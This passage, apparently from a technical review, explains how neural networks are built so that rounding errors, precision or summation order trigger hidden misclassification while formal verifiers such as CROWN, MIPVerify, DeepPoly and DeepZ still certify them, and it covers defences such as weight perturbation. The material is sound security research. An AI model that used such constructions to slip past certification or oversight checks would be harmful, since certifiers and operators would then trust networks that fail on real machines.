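Changing the verifier's precision does change what kind of mistake it can make. Suppose the verifier keeps six digits while the network still runs with three. The merged weight is now 1.0201 exactly, and the upper bound on $u$ is 0.00216, the true maximum for the real-valued network. With a rival score of 0.005 the verifier still returns "proved", and the deployed network still violates the claim. But suppose the attacker had chosen a rival score of 0.001:

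| Rival score | Digits in the verifier | Upper bound on $u$ | Verdict | True of the real-valued network? | True of the deployed network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3 | 0 | proved | yes | no |
| 0.005 | 6 | 0.00216 | proved | yes | no |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0 | proved | no | no |
| 0.001 | 6 | 0.00216 | unknown | no | no |

With the lower rival score, the three-digit verifier is wrong about the real-valued network too, and the extra digits correct the error. In general, more precision in the verifier reduces $r$ but does not change $d$. An attacker therefore has, if anything, more room to satisfy $-r < m < d$ when the verifier and network share a low precision than when the verifier is more precise.

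A verifier with the same precision as the network can still be wrong, even when its own computation has no rounding error. Suppose the weights are 8 and 0.125, the largest input is 1.27, the bias is $-1.27$ and the rival score is 0.005. The three-digit verifier gets a merged weight of 1, a sum of 1.27 and $u = 0$, all exactly, so rounding outward would make no difference. The deployed network computes $8 \times 1.27 = 10.16$ and rounds it to 10.2. Then it computes $0.125 \times 10.2 = 1.275$, a tie, which rounds to the even digit and becomes 1.28. This makes $u$ equal to 0.01 and changes the class. The verifier would have to allow for the rounding inside the network, as Miné's explicit error terms do.

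Szász and colleagues might still be right about Jia and Rinard's experiment if CROWN ran in 64-bit arithmetic there. Jia and Rinard don't state in their paper what precision CROWN ran in or which implementation they used. Jia doesn't mention CROWN in the instructions for reproducing the MIPVerify experiments in *realadv*, the paper's code repository.

CROWN's own code makes it at least plausible that Jia and Rinard's experiment used the same precision for the verifier and the network. The program Zhang (2018) published in *bound_crown.py* stores the slopes of the bounding lines in 32-bit arrays. It copies the last weight matrix and multiplies backwards from there, so the equivalent weights start out in the same format as the network's weights. For an always-active ReLU the slope is 1, which any format stores exactly. The program uses the ordinary matrix product, without outward rounding.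 If Jia and Rinard ran it on a network with 32-bit weights, it computed the equivalent weights in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for running a network in PyTorch.

What CROWN got wrong also depends on the precision it ran in. If it used 64-bit arithmetic, its errors were probably far smaller than $10^{-7}$, so its claim was very likely true of the real-valued network and false only of the deployed ones, as in the second row of the table. If it used 32-bit arithmetic, its errors could have been as large as the network's, and the certificate may have been false of the real-valued network too. Jia and Rinard report no evaluation of their network in exact arithmetic that would distinguish the two cases. Both are equally bad for a certifier, because CROWN approved a network that changes its class in all five implementations tested.

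### How far one small network goes

The experiment shows that wrong certificates of this kind exist, but not how easy they are to produce in general. Jia and Rinard describe one network with random weights, one incomplete verifier and one region around a random input. They don't say how many random networks their search would succeed on, or how the result depends on $\epsilon$ or the number of layers. The attack succeeded on five implementations, which is some evidence that it doesn't need a special coincidence, but the five runs share the same weights, so they are not independent trials. The example with the region ending at 1.4 shows that an unlucky choice of numbers can make the attack fail.

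The network also does nothing useful, since it recognises no digits and one of its two scores is a constant. To get a certifier to accept a network for real use, an attacker would have to combine the construction with a working classifier, which Jia and Rinard did not attempt. They also did not test verifiers other than CROWN in this way. The mechanism should apply to Fast-Lin, a special case of CROWN, and to other tools that compute equivalent weights with ordinary rounding. It gives no reason to expect the same failure from DeepZ or DeepPoly when the network runs on software that computes each neuron as a direct sum of products, because both verifiers allow for that arithmetic.

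Jia and Rinard nevertheless conclude in general that a verifier that doesn't soundly model floating-point arithmetic gives no safety guarantee against a malicious network, and that tuning its parameters cannot fix this. One network is enough to establish the first part of this conclusion for CROWN, because a single counterexample disproves a guarantee against malicious networks. They propose several remedies, including conservative solvers and quantized networks, but don't test any.

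The construction's main weakness as a backdoor is that the attacker lacks control over which inputs trigger it. Rounding noise determines which inputs near the corner change class, so the attacker has to find them by running the implementation he wants to fool. An input that works with one convolution routine may not work with another. He can enlarge the resulting change in the scores, but the construction gives him no simple pattern that he could add to any image to trigger the backdoor.

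## Rounding used as a switch, and which verifiers it fooled, 2021

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that gives the attacker a simple trigger. One neuron outputs either 0 or 1, and this value switches the rest of the network between two quite different behaviours. The attacker decides which inputs turn the neuron on, but a verifier that makes a particular rounding error reports that no input turns it on. In Jia and Rinard's network, by contrast, rounding pushes a score across a boundary by roughly a ten-millionth, and the attacker has to search for inputs where this happens.

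### The switch neuron

The basic network takes one number $x$ between 0 and 1 and passes it through three ReLU neurons in a row:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \quad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(\sigma A + 1), \quad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(\omega B - \omega + 1).$$

Its two scores are $y_1 = C$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2C)$, and the first class wins ties. The parameter $\sigma$ is a negative number that sets how steeply $B$ falls. (The $\omega$ here is a weight that the attacker chooses, rather than the fixed threshold defined earlier. In the tests it was at least $2^{54}$, twice the 64-bit threshold.)

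For every $x$ up to 0.5, $A$ is 0 and $B$ is 1, so $C$ is $\omega - \omega + 1 = 1$. The scores are 1 and 0, so the first class wins. Above 0.5, $B$ drops below 1, and the huge weight $\omega$ multiplies the shortfall. For example, with $\sigma = -3$ and $x = 0.6$, $B$ is 0.7, the input of $C$ is $1 - 0.3\,\omega$, and $C$ is 0. The scores are then 0 and 1. $C$ falls from 1 to 0 over a range of $x$ smaller than the gap between neighbouring 64-bit numbers, so it is in effect a step function.

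The largest value of $C$ is therefore $\omega - \omega + 1$, a sum whose computed result depends on the summation order:

| Order of addition | Result for $\omega = 2^{53}$ | Result for $\omega = 2^{54}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(\omega - \omega) + 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(\omega + 1) - \omega$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(1 - \omega) + \omega$ | 1 | 0 |

When $\omega = 2^{54}$, 64-bit arithmetic rounds both $\omega + 1$ and $\omega - 1$ to $\omega$. The 64-bit numbers just above $\omega$ are 4 apart, so $\omega + 1$ is closest to $\omega$. Those just below are 2 apart, so $\omega - 1$ falls halfway between two of them, and the tie goes to $\omega$. When $\omega = 2^{53}$, the format can store $\omega - 1$ exactly, so one of the two unfavourable orders gives the right answer. This fits the remark by Zombori and colleagues that smaller weights do not guarantee a successful attack.

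They assume that the deployed network adds the bias, here 1, last, which gives the correct result of 1. MIPVerify's solver rearranges the constraints using internal heuristics that the user can hardly control. If it combines the 1 with one of the large terms first, it finds that the input of $C$ never exceeds 0.

A rounding error would also be especially damaging before MIPVerify's main search, when it computes bounds on every ReLU's input, first with intervals and then with the solver. If the upper bound is 0 or less, MIPVerify replaces the neuron with the constant 0. A rounding error here would delete the switch, and the exhaustive search would then run on a network in which the first class can never win. Zombori and colleagues do not establish whether the error happens at this stage or later.

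The deployed network makes no relevant rounding error here, so it behaves like the real-valued network, and the verifier is wrong about both. If other software added $\omega$ and 1 first when running the network, the switch would stay at 0 and the verifier's answer would be correct for that deployment. However, Zombori and colleagues conjecture that an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition in a similar way.

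### Results on MIPVerify

To test the basic network, Zombori and colleagues drew 500 random values of $\sigma$ between $-15$ and $-2$ and combined each with every power of two from $2^{54}$ to $2^{70}$ as $\omega$, which gave 8,500 networks. For each one they used MIPVerify to check whether any valid input gets a different class from $x = 0.75$. The correct answer is always yes, since half of the input range belongs to the other class. They ran MIPVerify with the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK, and it returned the wrong answer for all 8,500 networks with each solver.

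They also showed that an attacker can disguise the large weights and build the switch into a working classifier. They used an MNIST classifier trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1. The modified network shifts its answer to the next digit, so that a 3 becomes a 4, whenever the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so accuracy on the ordinary test images stayed at 98.11%.

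MIPVerify, using Gurobi, reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier. Adversarial error is the share of test images for which some input within the permitted distance is misclassified. The true value was 100%, because brightening one pixel by slightly more than 0.05 is permitted for any image and always changes the predicted class.

Two ordinary methods that search for adversarial examples without proving anything did better than the verifier on this network. PGD, which follows the gradient of the network's error, succeeded on more than 30% of images, and the Brendel-Bethge attack on more than 90%. PGD benefited because the original classifier's gradient happened to favour a brighter corner pixel. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from random images, most of which already have a bright enough corner. With a more specific trigger pattern, both methods succeeded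 on less than 3% of images, the same rate as on the unmodified classifier. A certifier should still run such searches, but they don't replace a correct proof.

### What intervals retain and a solver can lose

Incomplete verifiers that only propagate bounds don't necessarily make the solver's mistake. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which uses no solver. It describes neurons by linear expressions, switches to plain intervals when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, and rounds the bounds outward. If the bounds don't settle the question, it runs the network at the midpoint of the region to look for a counterexample, then halves the region and tries again. Repeated halving makes ReluVal complete in principle, but a single pass works like an incomplete verifier.

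Take $\sigma = -3$ and the whole range $[0,1]$. $A$ lies in $[0, 0.5]$. The input of $B$ lies in $[-0.5, 1]$, so $B$ lies in $[0,1]$ and $\omega B$ in $[0, \omega]$. Adding the remaining terms in the default order, with the bias last, gives

$$[0, \omega] - \omega = [-\omega, 0], \qquad [-\omega, 0] + 1 = [1 - \omega,\ 1].$$

Outward rounding may lower the left end a little, but after the ReLU, $C$ still lies in $[0,1]$, which contains both values of the switch. The other score also lies in $[0,1]$, so the pass cannot prove which class wins. ReluVal then runs the network at the midpoint, $x = 0.5$, where $C$ is 1, and finds a genuine counterexample. Zombori and colleagues found that ReluVal detected the adversarial inputs in every setting they tried.

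Outward rounding protects a verifier even when the order of operations is unfavourable, as it did for $\omega + 1 - \omega$ in section 1. If a verifier adds the 1 before subtracting $\omega = 2^{54}$, with ordinary rounding it wrongly concludes that $C$ is never active. With outward rounding it gets $[0,4]$ for $C$, which still contains 1.

The real-valued network has $C = 1$ for half of its inputs, so any correct bounds on its $C$ must include 1. This switch therefore cannot fool a verifier that is sound for the real-valued network, however the verifier computes its bounds. The argument assumes that the deployed network behaves like the real-valued one, and the 2025 networks were deliberately built to violate that assumption.

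Loose bounds also hinder the attacker here, because the large weight multiplies any slack. If a verifier's upper bound on $B$ is 1.001 instead of 1, its upper bound on the input of $C$ becomes about $0.001\,\omega$, or $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ for $\omega = 2^{54}$. The verifier will then return "unknown" whether or not it loses the 1. To deceive an incomplete verifier with such a neuron, the attacker must make the verifier's bounds on all the neuron's inputs practically exact.

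Zombori and colleagues noticed a weakness in ReluVal's published code, which widens intervals by a fixed constant instead of scaling the amount to the size of the numbers. ReluVal works in 32-bit arithmetic, where the numbers just above $2^{54}$ are $2^{31}$ apart, so adding a small constant to $2^{54}$ leaves it unchanged. Because of this and the unreliable coefficients mentioned in section 1, they thought someone could probably design an attack specifically for ReluVal's code. The problem also affects later tools. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 workshop paper, notes that few verifiers described as sound and complete treat floating-point arithmetic rigorously.

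### Three more verifiers

Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, adds a linear programming solver, lp_solve. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes how Neurify encloses uncertain ReLUs between parallel lines, then splits the most influential ones into their active and inactive cases. It passes the resulting constraints to lp_solve and returns "safe" if lp_solve reports that no input satisfies the constraints for a violation. Neurify rounds its own intervals outward, but this cannot correct a rounding error inside lp_solve.

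Zombori and colleagues also tried nnenum and RefinePoly. nnenum tracks geometric sets defined by linear constraints through the network, and RefinePoly combines DeepPoly with the same kind of mixed-integer optimisation that MIPVerify uses.

| Verifier | Basic network | MNIST network with the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | correct | not run, since the code cannot handle convolutions |
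| Neurify | wrong for radii above about 0.85 | "safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | correct, but wrong after a small change to the network | "safe" for 180 of 980 images, "unknown" for 800 |
| RefinePoly | not run | "safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided on 947 |

Every "safe" in the last column is wrong. The small change that caused nnenum to return a wrong result made the switch respond only to inputs from 0.475 to 0.5, instead of all inputs up to 0.5.

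Zombori and colleagues call these tests preliminary. They ran each tool's public code without tuning parameters and changed it only where they had to. Neurify's result looks the worst but is hard to interpret because infinite values and NaNs appeared among its bounds, so its 1,000 wrong answers may come from a programming fault rather than from the solver. On the unmodified classifier, Neurify stopped with error messages for some images and never finished for others, though the answers it did return were correct.

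RefinePoly's 33 errors are more informative because it had proved 928 of the 980 images safe for the original classifier. With the switch added, it correctly left most of those images undecided, as one would expect if the large weight had magnified the slack. The optimisation stage is the likely cause of the remaining 33, since DeepPoly's bounds are supposed to allow for rounding. But Zombori and colleagues did not run DeepPoly without that stage, and they could not reproduce its published measurements exactly, so a fault in the bounds remains possible.

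The tests alone don't show that interval methods are safer than methods with a solver, because ReluVal processed only the basic network, and nnenum was also correct on that network until Zombori and colleagues changed it. The interval calculation is better evidence because it applies to any correct implementation. For the same reason, this switch cannot fool an incomplete verifier that computes all its bounds with outward rounding and returns "proved" based only on those bounds. If the verifier also uses a solver to tighten loose bounds, a single wrong result from the solver can make it return a wrong answer.

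### Random changes to the weights

Zombori and colleagues also proposed a defence in which, before verification, the certifier multiplies each weight and bias by $1 + u$, where $u$ is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, drawn separately for each parameter. (This $\epsilon$ is the size of the noise, not the radius of the verified region.) The noise hardly changes an ordinary trained network. For the host classifier without the switch, noise of $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-6}$ left the accuracy and MIPVerify's result on every test image unchanged. With noise of $10^{-3}$, the adversarial error went from 4.38% to 4.37%.

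The switch is far more sensitive, because it needs two enormous terms to cancel exactly. Four parameters contribute to those terms: the bias of $B$, the two large weights, and the constant that the second large weight multiplies. For $x$ below 0.5, the input of $C$ changes from 1 to approximately

$$1 + \omega\,(u_0 + u_1 - u_2 - u_3).$$

With $\omega = 2^{54}$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$, the product $\omega\epsilon$ is about 18 million. The sum in the brackets is as likely to be negative as positive, and it is almost never close enough to zero for the 1 to matter.

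If the sum is positive, $C$ takes a value in the millions. The network still behaves as the attacker intended, but the verifier can now detect that $C$ can be active even if rounding removes the 1. A solver might compute 10,000,000 instead of 10,000,001, but both are positive. If the sum is negative, $C$ is 0 for every input, which removes the hidden behaviour. The verifier then correctly finds nothing wrong with the perturbed network, although the attacker's original still contains a working switch. Each outcome has a probability of about 50%.

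A certifier can handle the second outcome by repeating the procedure with fresh noise. The chance that the noise disables the switch in all of ten independent attempts is about 1 in 1,000. Alternatively, the certifier can approve the perturbed copy instead of the submitted network, because the noise has either exposed or disabled the switch in that copy. This seems better if the certifier can control which copy people run.

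In the experiments, Zombori and colleagues kept only perturbed networks in which the switch still worked. MIPVerify with Gurobi then gave the right answer for all the basic networks and for those with disguised weights. For the MNIST network, they verified one perturbed copy at each noise level:

| Noise level $\epsilon$ | Test images for which MIPVerify revealed the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 75.85% |
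| $10^{-6}$ | 91.03% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 98.3% |

The smallest noise worked best, but the paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that larger noise leaves a larger remainder in $C$, and solvers have difficulty with numbers of very different sizes. Even 75.85% is enough to reject the whole network, because that takes only one confirmed counterexample. Someone who relies on a certificate for an individual image is less well protected, because even in the best case the verifier missed the hidden behaviour for 1.7% of images.

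The noise has to be small enough that it barely affects ordinary networks and large enough that $\omega\epsilon$ is much greater than 1. It also has to remain after the weights are stored. Noise of $10^{-9}$ is suitable for 64-bit weights, but a 32-bit format would round every weight back to its original value, since the change is smaller than half the distance to the next representable number.

Zombori and colleagues offer the perturbation only as a defence against their own attack, and they conjecture that other kinds of numerical attack are possible. The perturbation works because this switch depends on an exact cancellation. They also considered giving the verifier more precision than the network, which might work against this switch. But an attacker could then design a network that makes a rounding error when it runs, which the more precise verifier would miss. The detector neurons published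 in 2025 rely on errors of that kind.

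## Networks that respond to the machine they run on, 2025

The switch neuron of 2021 worked only if the verifier made a rounding error. In July 2025 Szász and colleagues, two of whom had helped to build that switch, published networks that work even if the verifier makes no error. One neuron adds constants whose total depends on the machine's precision or summation order, and this total determines how the rest of the network behaves. A verifier can therefore bound the real-valued network without error and still certify a network that misclassifies nearly every image on the machine that runs it.

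### Two meanings of soundness

Earlier papers used "sound" for two different guarantees. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds, though computed in floating-point arithmetic, contain the output of the real-valued network. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. A single input may have several such outputs. A network spread over several graphics chips, they explain in their lay summary, may return a different result each time it runs.

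Let $f(x)$ be the output of the real-valued network. Let $D$ be the set of all the ways in which the deployment might carry out the computation (its precision, its summation orders, its algorithms), and let $f_d(x)$ be the result when it uses way $d$. For bounds $l$ and $u$ over a region $R$, the two guarantees are

$$\text{theoretical:}\quad l \le f(x) \le u \quad \text{for all } x \in R,$$

$$\text{practical:}\quad l \le f_d(x) \le u \quad \text{for all } x \in R \text{ and all } d \in D.$$

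Bounds that are correct for a real-valued network can be wrong for its 32-bit version, and vice versa. For the small network in section 1 that computes $x + \omega - \omega$, the bounds $[0.5, 1]$ are correct only for the real-valued version, and the bounds $[0, 0]$ only for the 32-bit one.

Zombori and colleagues had already distinguished theoretical from practical soundness in 2021. The 2025 paper adds a proof that outward rounding, the standard remedy, gives only theoretical soundness.

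### A correct interval that misses the deployed result

The proof is a single counterexample, a neuron that adds $\omega$, 1 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, where $\omega = 2^{53}$. The exact total is $\omega + 2$.

Suppose the verifier adds the two ones first. It gets 2, then $\omega + 2$, both of which the format can store exactly. Outward rounding moves a bound only when the exact result is not representable, so the verifier's interval is the single point $[\omega+2, \omega+2]$. Suppose the deployed network instead starts with $\omega$. The sum $\omega + 1$ is a tie and rounds to $\omega$. Adding the other 1 produces the same tie, so the neuron returns $\omega$, which is outside the interval.

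Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides on the same work, compares three orders:

| Order of addition | 64-bit result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| $(\omega + 1) + 1$ | $\omega$ | $[\omega,\ \omega + 4]$ |
| $(1 + \omega) + 1$ | $\omega$ | $[\omega,\ \omega + 4]$ |
| $(1 + 1) + \omega$ | $\omega + 2$ | $[\omega + 2,\ \omega + 2]$ |

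Only the last interval is too narrow. It comes from adding the small terms first, which numerical programmers often do because it is the most accurate order. The interval $[\omega+2, \omega+2]$ is the best possible for the real-valued network. It fails on the deployed network because the verifier accounted only for rounding in its own computation, which had none, and the network's computation rounded twice.

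If the verifier knows the order and follows it, intervals do work. Szász and colleagues prove this as well, and the argument is short. Let $a$ and $b$ be two values that the deployed network has computed, and suppose they lie in the verifier's intervals $[a^-, a^+]$ and $[b^-, b^+]$. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so

$$\mathrm{down}(a^- + b^-) \le \mathrm{down}(a+b) \le \mathrm{fl}(a+b) \le \mathrm{up}(a+b) \le \mathrm{up}(a^+ + b^+).$$

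The rounded sum therefore lies in the verifier's new interval. The same reasoning covers multiplication, and a ReLU involves no rounding. One can repeat this step for every operation from the input to the output. The proof holds only if the verifier rounds in the network's own format or a coarser one, and the deployed network carries out exactly the operations that the verifier followed.

To meet the second requirement, a certifier must determine the summation order, which the submitted network doesn't specify. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations run by someone else, mentions a tool, FPRev, that reconstructs this order from the behaviour of the software and hardware. The recovered order is valid for the configuration tested.

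### Linear expressions and zonotopes

CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ regroup terms as if in real arithmetic when they collect the coefficients of their linear expressions. DeepZ and DeepPoly also widen their bounds with Miné's error terms, which allow for a relative error at each addition whether or not the verifier's own sum needed rounding. One might therefore expect these bounds to cover other orders of addition too.

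In the three-term example, the widening is enough. For 64-bit numbers, Miné's rule allows a relative error of $2^{-52}$, which at the size of $\omega$ is an absolute error of 2. This extends the interval around $\omega + 2$ down to $\omega$. But the widening is not enough for longer sums, such as one with a hundred ones instead of two. If the analysis adds the ones together first, their error terms are negligible, and the final addition of $\omega$ contributes an error of about 2. Even with some extra units for the analysis's own outward rounding, the interval stays close to $\omega + 100$. A machine that starts from $\omega$ and adds the ones singly loses each of them to rounding and returns $\omega$, which is outside the interval.

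If the analysis had followed the machine's order, it would have added an error of about 2 at each of the hundred additions, and the interval would have reached roughly 200 below $\omega + 100$, far enough to include $\omega$. So Miné's rule is correct for the programs he designed it for, whose source code fixes the order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that verifiers based on linear expressions and on zonotopes have the same weakness as plain intervals, even when they use this widening. Neurons with a hundred inputs are common in image classifiers, so the example doesn't depend on an unusual structure.

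### Sums that register precision or order

A detector neuron turns such a discrepancy into a signal by subtracting $\omega$. The values $\omega$ and $\omega + 2$ differ by about one part in $5 \times 10^{15}$, but the subtraction leaves 0 or 2, which the following layers can easily tell apart.

The detector for precision is the sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from section 1, which is 0 in 32-bit and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A verifier that works in 64-bit arithmetic gets the interval $[1,1]$, even with outward rounding. If the network then runs in 32-bit arithmetic, the neuron's value is 0, which is outside that interval. A verifier that works in 32-bit arithmetic with ordinary rounding gets 0, so the attacker only needs to attach the bad behaviour to the value 1 instead. Only outward rounding in 32-bit arithmetic would give an interval that contains both values.

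None of the three terms depends on the image, so the verifier's bounds on them have no slack. An incomplete verifier therefore loses the accidental protection it had against the 2021 switch.

Detecting the order is harder, because the detector has to distinguish machines that use the same precision. A sum of four terms shows why a verifier will catch some of these detectors and miss others. Let the terms be $\omega$, 1, 1 and $-\omega$, with $\omega = 2^{53}$, and let the machine add them one after another. The exact total is 2.

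| Terms in the order of addition | 64-bit result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| $\omega,\ 1,\ 1,\ -\omega$ | 0 | $[0, 4]$ |
| $\omega,\ 1,\ -\omega,\ 1$ | 1 | $[1, 3]$ |
| $\omega,\ -\omega,\ 1,\ 1$ | 2 | $[2, 2]$ |
| $1,\ 1,\ \omega,\ -\omega$ | 2 | $[2, 2]$ |

Of the twelve distinct sequences, two give 0, two give 1, and the other eight give the correct 2. If a network misbehaves when the total is 1, a verifier that adds in either of the first two orders in the table will find this possible, and one that adds in either of the last two will rule it out. If the network misbehaves only when the total is 0, a verifier that adds in the order $\omega, 1, -\omega, 1$ also misses it, even with outward rounding, because its interval starts at 1. With more terms, an attacker can single out still rarer orders. The rarer the order that triggers the bad behaviour, the less likely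 the verifier's own computation, or the widening around it, is to include it.

Szász and colleagues built three order detectors, Order1, Order2 and Order3. Each was harder for the verifiers than the one before. Order3 is an especially good example of the rare order, because its bad behaviour never appeared on any machine they tried.

### The experiments

The networks classify MNIST digits. Szász and colleagues ran them at different precisions and in eight deployment environments. Where the detector did not respond, the network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly, matching the MNIST network with the hidden behaviour in the 2021 experiments. Accuracy fell to 0.11% where the detector did respond, so an attacker doesn't have to search for images that the network misclassifies.

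They then gave 100 MNIST images to ten verifier configurations and checked whether each one detected that the network could misbehave. All ten missed it with the precision detector and with Order3, some missed it with Order2, and none missed it with Order1.

The results for DeepPoly and DeepZ matter most here, because neither of the earlier constructions gave a reason to expect these verifiers to return "proved" wrongly. On detector networks that made them return wrong results, DeepPoly still reported 96% of the images as robust and DeepZ 94%. The few "unknown" results are not evidence that the verifiers detected the construction, since both also return "unknown" for some images on ordinary networks.

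The precision result is the strongest of the four, because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both in everyday use and the failure requires only that the verifier and the network use different ones. The Order3 result shows that all ten configurations leave out some summation order that the definition of practical soundness includes, but not that any existing machine would use that order. A certifier who knew that the network would only ever run in the eight tested environments could safely have trusted the verifiers on it. The verifiers' success on Order1 is weak evidence of any defence against changes of order, because a verifier can catch such a detector simply by adding the terms in an order that reveals it.

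The test networks would also be easy to notice if used in an attack. Anyone who runs one on a few dozen labelled images in an environment that triggers the detector will see it misclassify nearly all of them. The danger is greater when the certifier tests the network on one machine and the operator runs it on another, or when the environment changes after approval.

The three constructions described so far rely on the same principle. If a verifier leaves out a feature of execution that a neuron can register, a network can be built whose output depends on that feature. In Jia and Rinard's network the feature was the rounding after each layer, which CROWN skips when it merges weights. In the 2021 switch it was the position of the bias in the sum, which the solver changed. Szász and colleagues chose precision and summation order, and others have since found more such features. Möller, Pirch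 and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, showed that small differences between the mathematical libraries of Intel, Nvidia and Apple can be selectively amplified. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, made trained image classifiers give different answers for a chosen image on different Nvidia chips, with success rates above 90% for nearly every pair of devices.

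Both conditions in the principle are necessary. If the verifier's bounds already cover the feature, as they do for a known order with outward rounding, the attacker cannot exploit it. A detector neuron also cannot detect a feature that leaves every sum unchanged.

### How much real machines differ

The attacks matter in practice because common machines do not all add numbers in the same order. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example with a single trained network on three processors, two from Intel and one from AMD. For one picture, all three return "Shirt", with confidences that differ only in the eighth decimal place. For another input, where the leading scores are close to 0.5, the Intel processors return "Shirt" and the AMD processor returns "Coat".

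For the main study, Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed networks on fixed inputs on 75 platforms, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs, and compared the final lists of class probabilities bit by bit. A single network and input produced up to 26 different lists. The CPUs fell into 3 to 16 groups with identical outputs, depending on the network, and each CPU gave the same result every time. On the GPUs, the output changed between runs on the same chip in 39 of 99 cases.

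On ordinary processors, outputs differ mainly because of the width of the instructions that handle several numbers at once. A processor that adds eight numbers at a time groups the terms of a sum differently from one that adds sixteen. The number of cores also matters because each core adds up its own share of the numbers before the machine combines the results. In one comparison of nine processor types, going from 2 cores to 16 reduced the number of different outputs from five to three, because each core had too little work to use the wider instructions.

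On graphics chips, the software chooses among several algorithms for each convolution. It times each one once, just before the first run, and picks the fastest, so chance delays can change the choice. On one Nvidia P100, 33 runs of the same network on the same data used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. TensorFlow, the library that Schlögl and colleagues used, has a setting that picks the first available algorithm instead of the fastest. The choice then no longer depends on timing, but different chips support different algorithms, so two machines with the same setting can still produce different outputs.

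Higher precision doesn't eliminate the differences. Schlögl and colleagues ran one network on a set of ordinary processors and got nine different outputs in 32-bit arithmetic, four in 64-bit and three in 16-bit.

The order of addition within a single sum is a second source of variation. On a graphics chip, many groups of threads may each add their part to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order depends on timing. Schlögl and colleagues found no such effect in their convolutional networks once they controlled for the other causes. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in software that does add this way, and found that the order alone can change the class assigned to the same input.

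Shanmugavelu and colleagues' simplest test was a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, run in 64-bit arithmetic on points exactly on the decision boundary, where the true score is 0. They arranged the weights so that only 1,000 orders of addition were essentially different, and tried them all. The computed score ranged over about $\pm 3 \times 10^{-9}$. In 1,000 identical runs on a real chip, the range was less than a third as wide, about $\pm 0.9 \times 10^{-9}$. When they moved the decision away from the boundary in steps of $10^{-12}$, the class stopped changing after 700 steps in the real runs, but only after 2,400 steps when they allowed every order.

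Other programs on the same chip can change the order of addition. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in a separate process and searched for the matrix size that pushed the classifier towards the answer they wanted. For every boundary input where some order produced that answer, they got it at least 82.7% of the time. They repeated the experiment on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network of linked documents or similar items. They report that standard measurements of robustness can be up to 4.6% too high because these measurements ignore the order of addition. The exact number is uncertain, because their table gives a fall of 4.1% for the case they cite, from an average of 316 correct answers out of 500 in ordinary runs to 303 with the matrix multiplications in the background. Averages without such an attack hardly changed.

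They also recorded the order in which an Nvidia GH200 combined the parts of a long sum. With nothing else running on the chip, the rank correlation between the orders from two runs was between 0.31 and 0.70, where 1 means the orders are identical. Background programs changed the pattern, and so did dividing the chip among several users, as cloud providers do. Limiting the chip's electrical power had no noticeable effect, so a neuron probably could not detect a power limit through the order of a sum.

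Large language models show similar variation. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the small numerical deviations to identify, from outside the model, the combination of hardware and software it runs on. The same deviations are available to a neuron inside the network.

This variation is mostly harmless in networks not built to exploit it. Schlögl and colleagues rarely saw a class change on natural inputs. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that a numerical difference does not matter while the margin is large, but becomes visible when it changes the leading class. A detector neuron removes the protection of a large margin by turning the same rounding errors into a difference of 1 or 2, whatever the image.

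### Whether the verifiers were wrong

Szász and colleagues conclude that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of fails to guarantee the safety of deployed networks. A developer of one of these verifiers could reply that its result was not wrong, because it proved a true statement about a mathematical function.

This reply has considerable merit. A theorem about the real-valued network means the same thing to everyone and stays true when the operator buys a new graphics chip or updates a library, while a theorem about a deployed network may not hold after either change. Practical soundness is also harder to compute, because the verifier has to allow for the worst of many possible summation orders. Some recent work deliberately keeps the older target. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes interval-based solvers with outward rounding,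 which give rigorous bounds on the real-valued network. As the three-term example shows, such bounds can still exclude the value a machine returns.

The reply is less convincing for tools whose papers advertise soundness under floating-point arithmetic, such as DeepZ and DeepPoly. Most readers would take this claim to cover the network they are going to run. The claim is defensible if it covers only networks that use a suitable precision and the summation order that the tool assumes, but a user who doesn't know about this restriction will draw the wrong conclusion from the certificate. Other work verifies the deployed network instead. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), for example, treats the network as a piece of software.

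The disagreement matters more when an attacker made the network. A certificate for the real-valued network is good evidence about the deployed one if the network was trained honestly, but an attacker also decides how far the two differ. The same certificate is then compatible with an accuracy of 98.11% and with one of 0.11%, so a certifier who has to approve or reject the network learns almost nothing from it about how the network behaves on the operator's machine. It then seems fair to call an approval wrong, even if the verifier's proof is correct.

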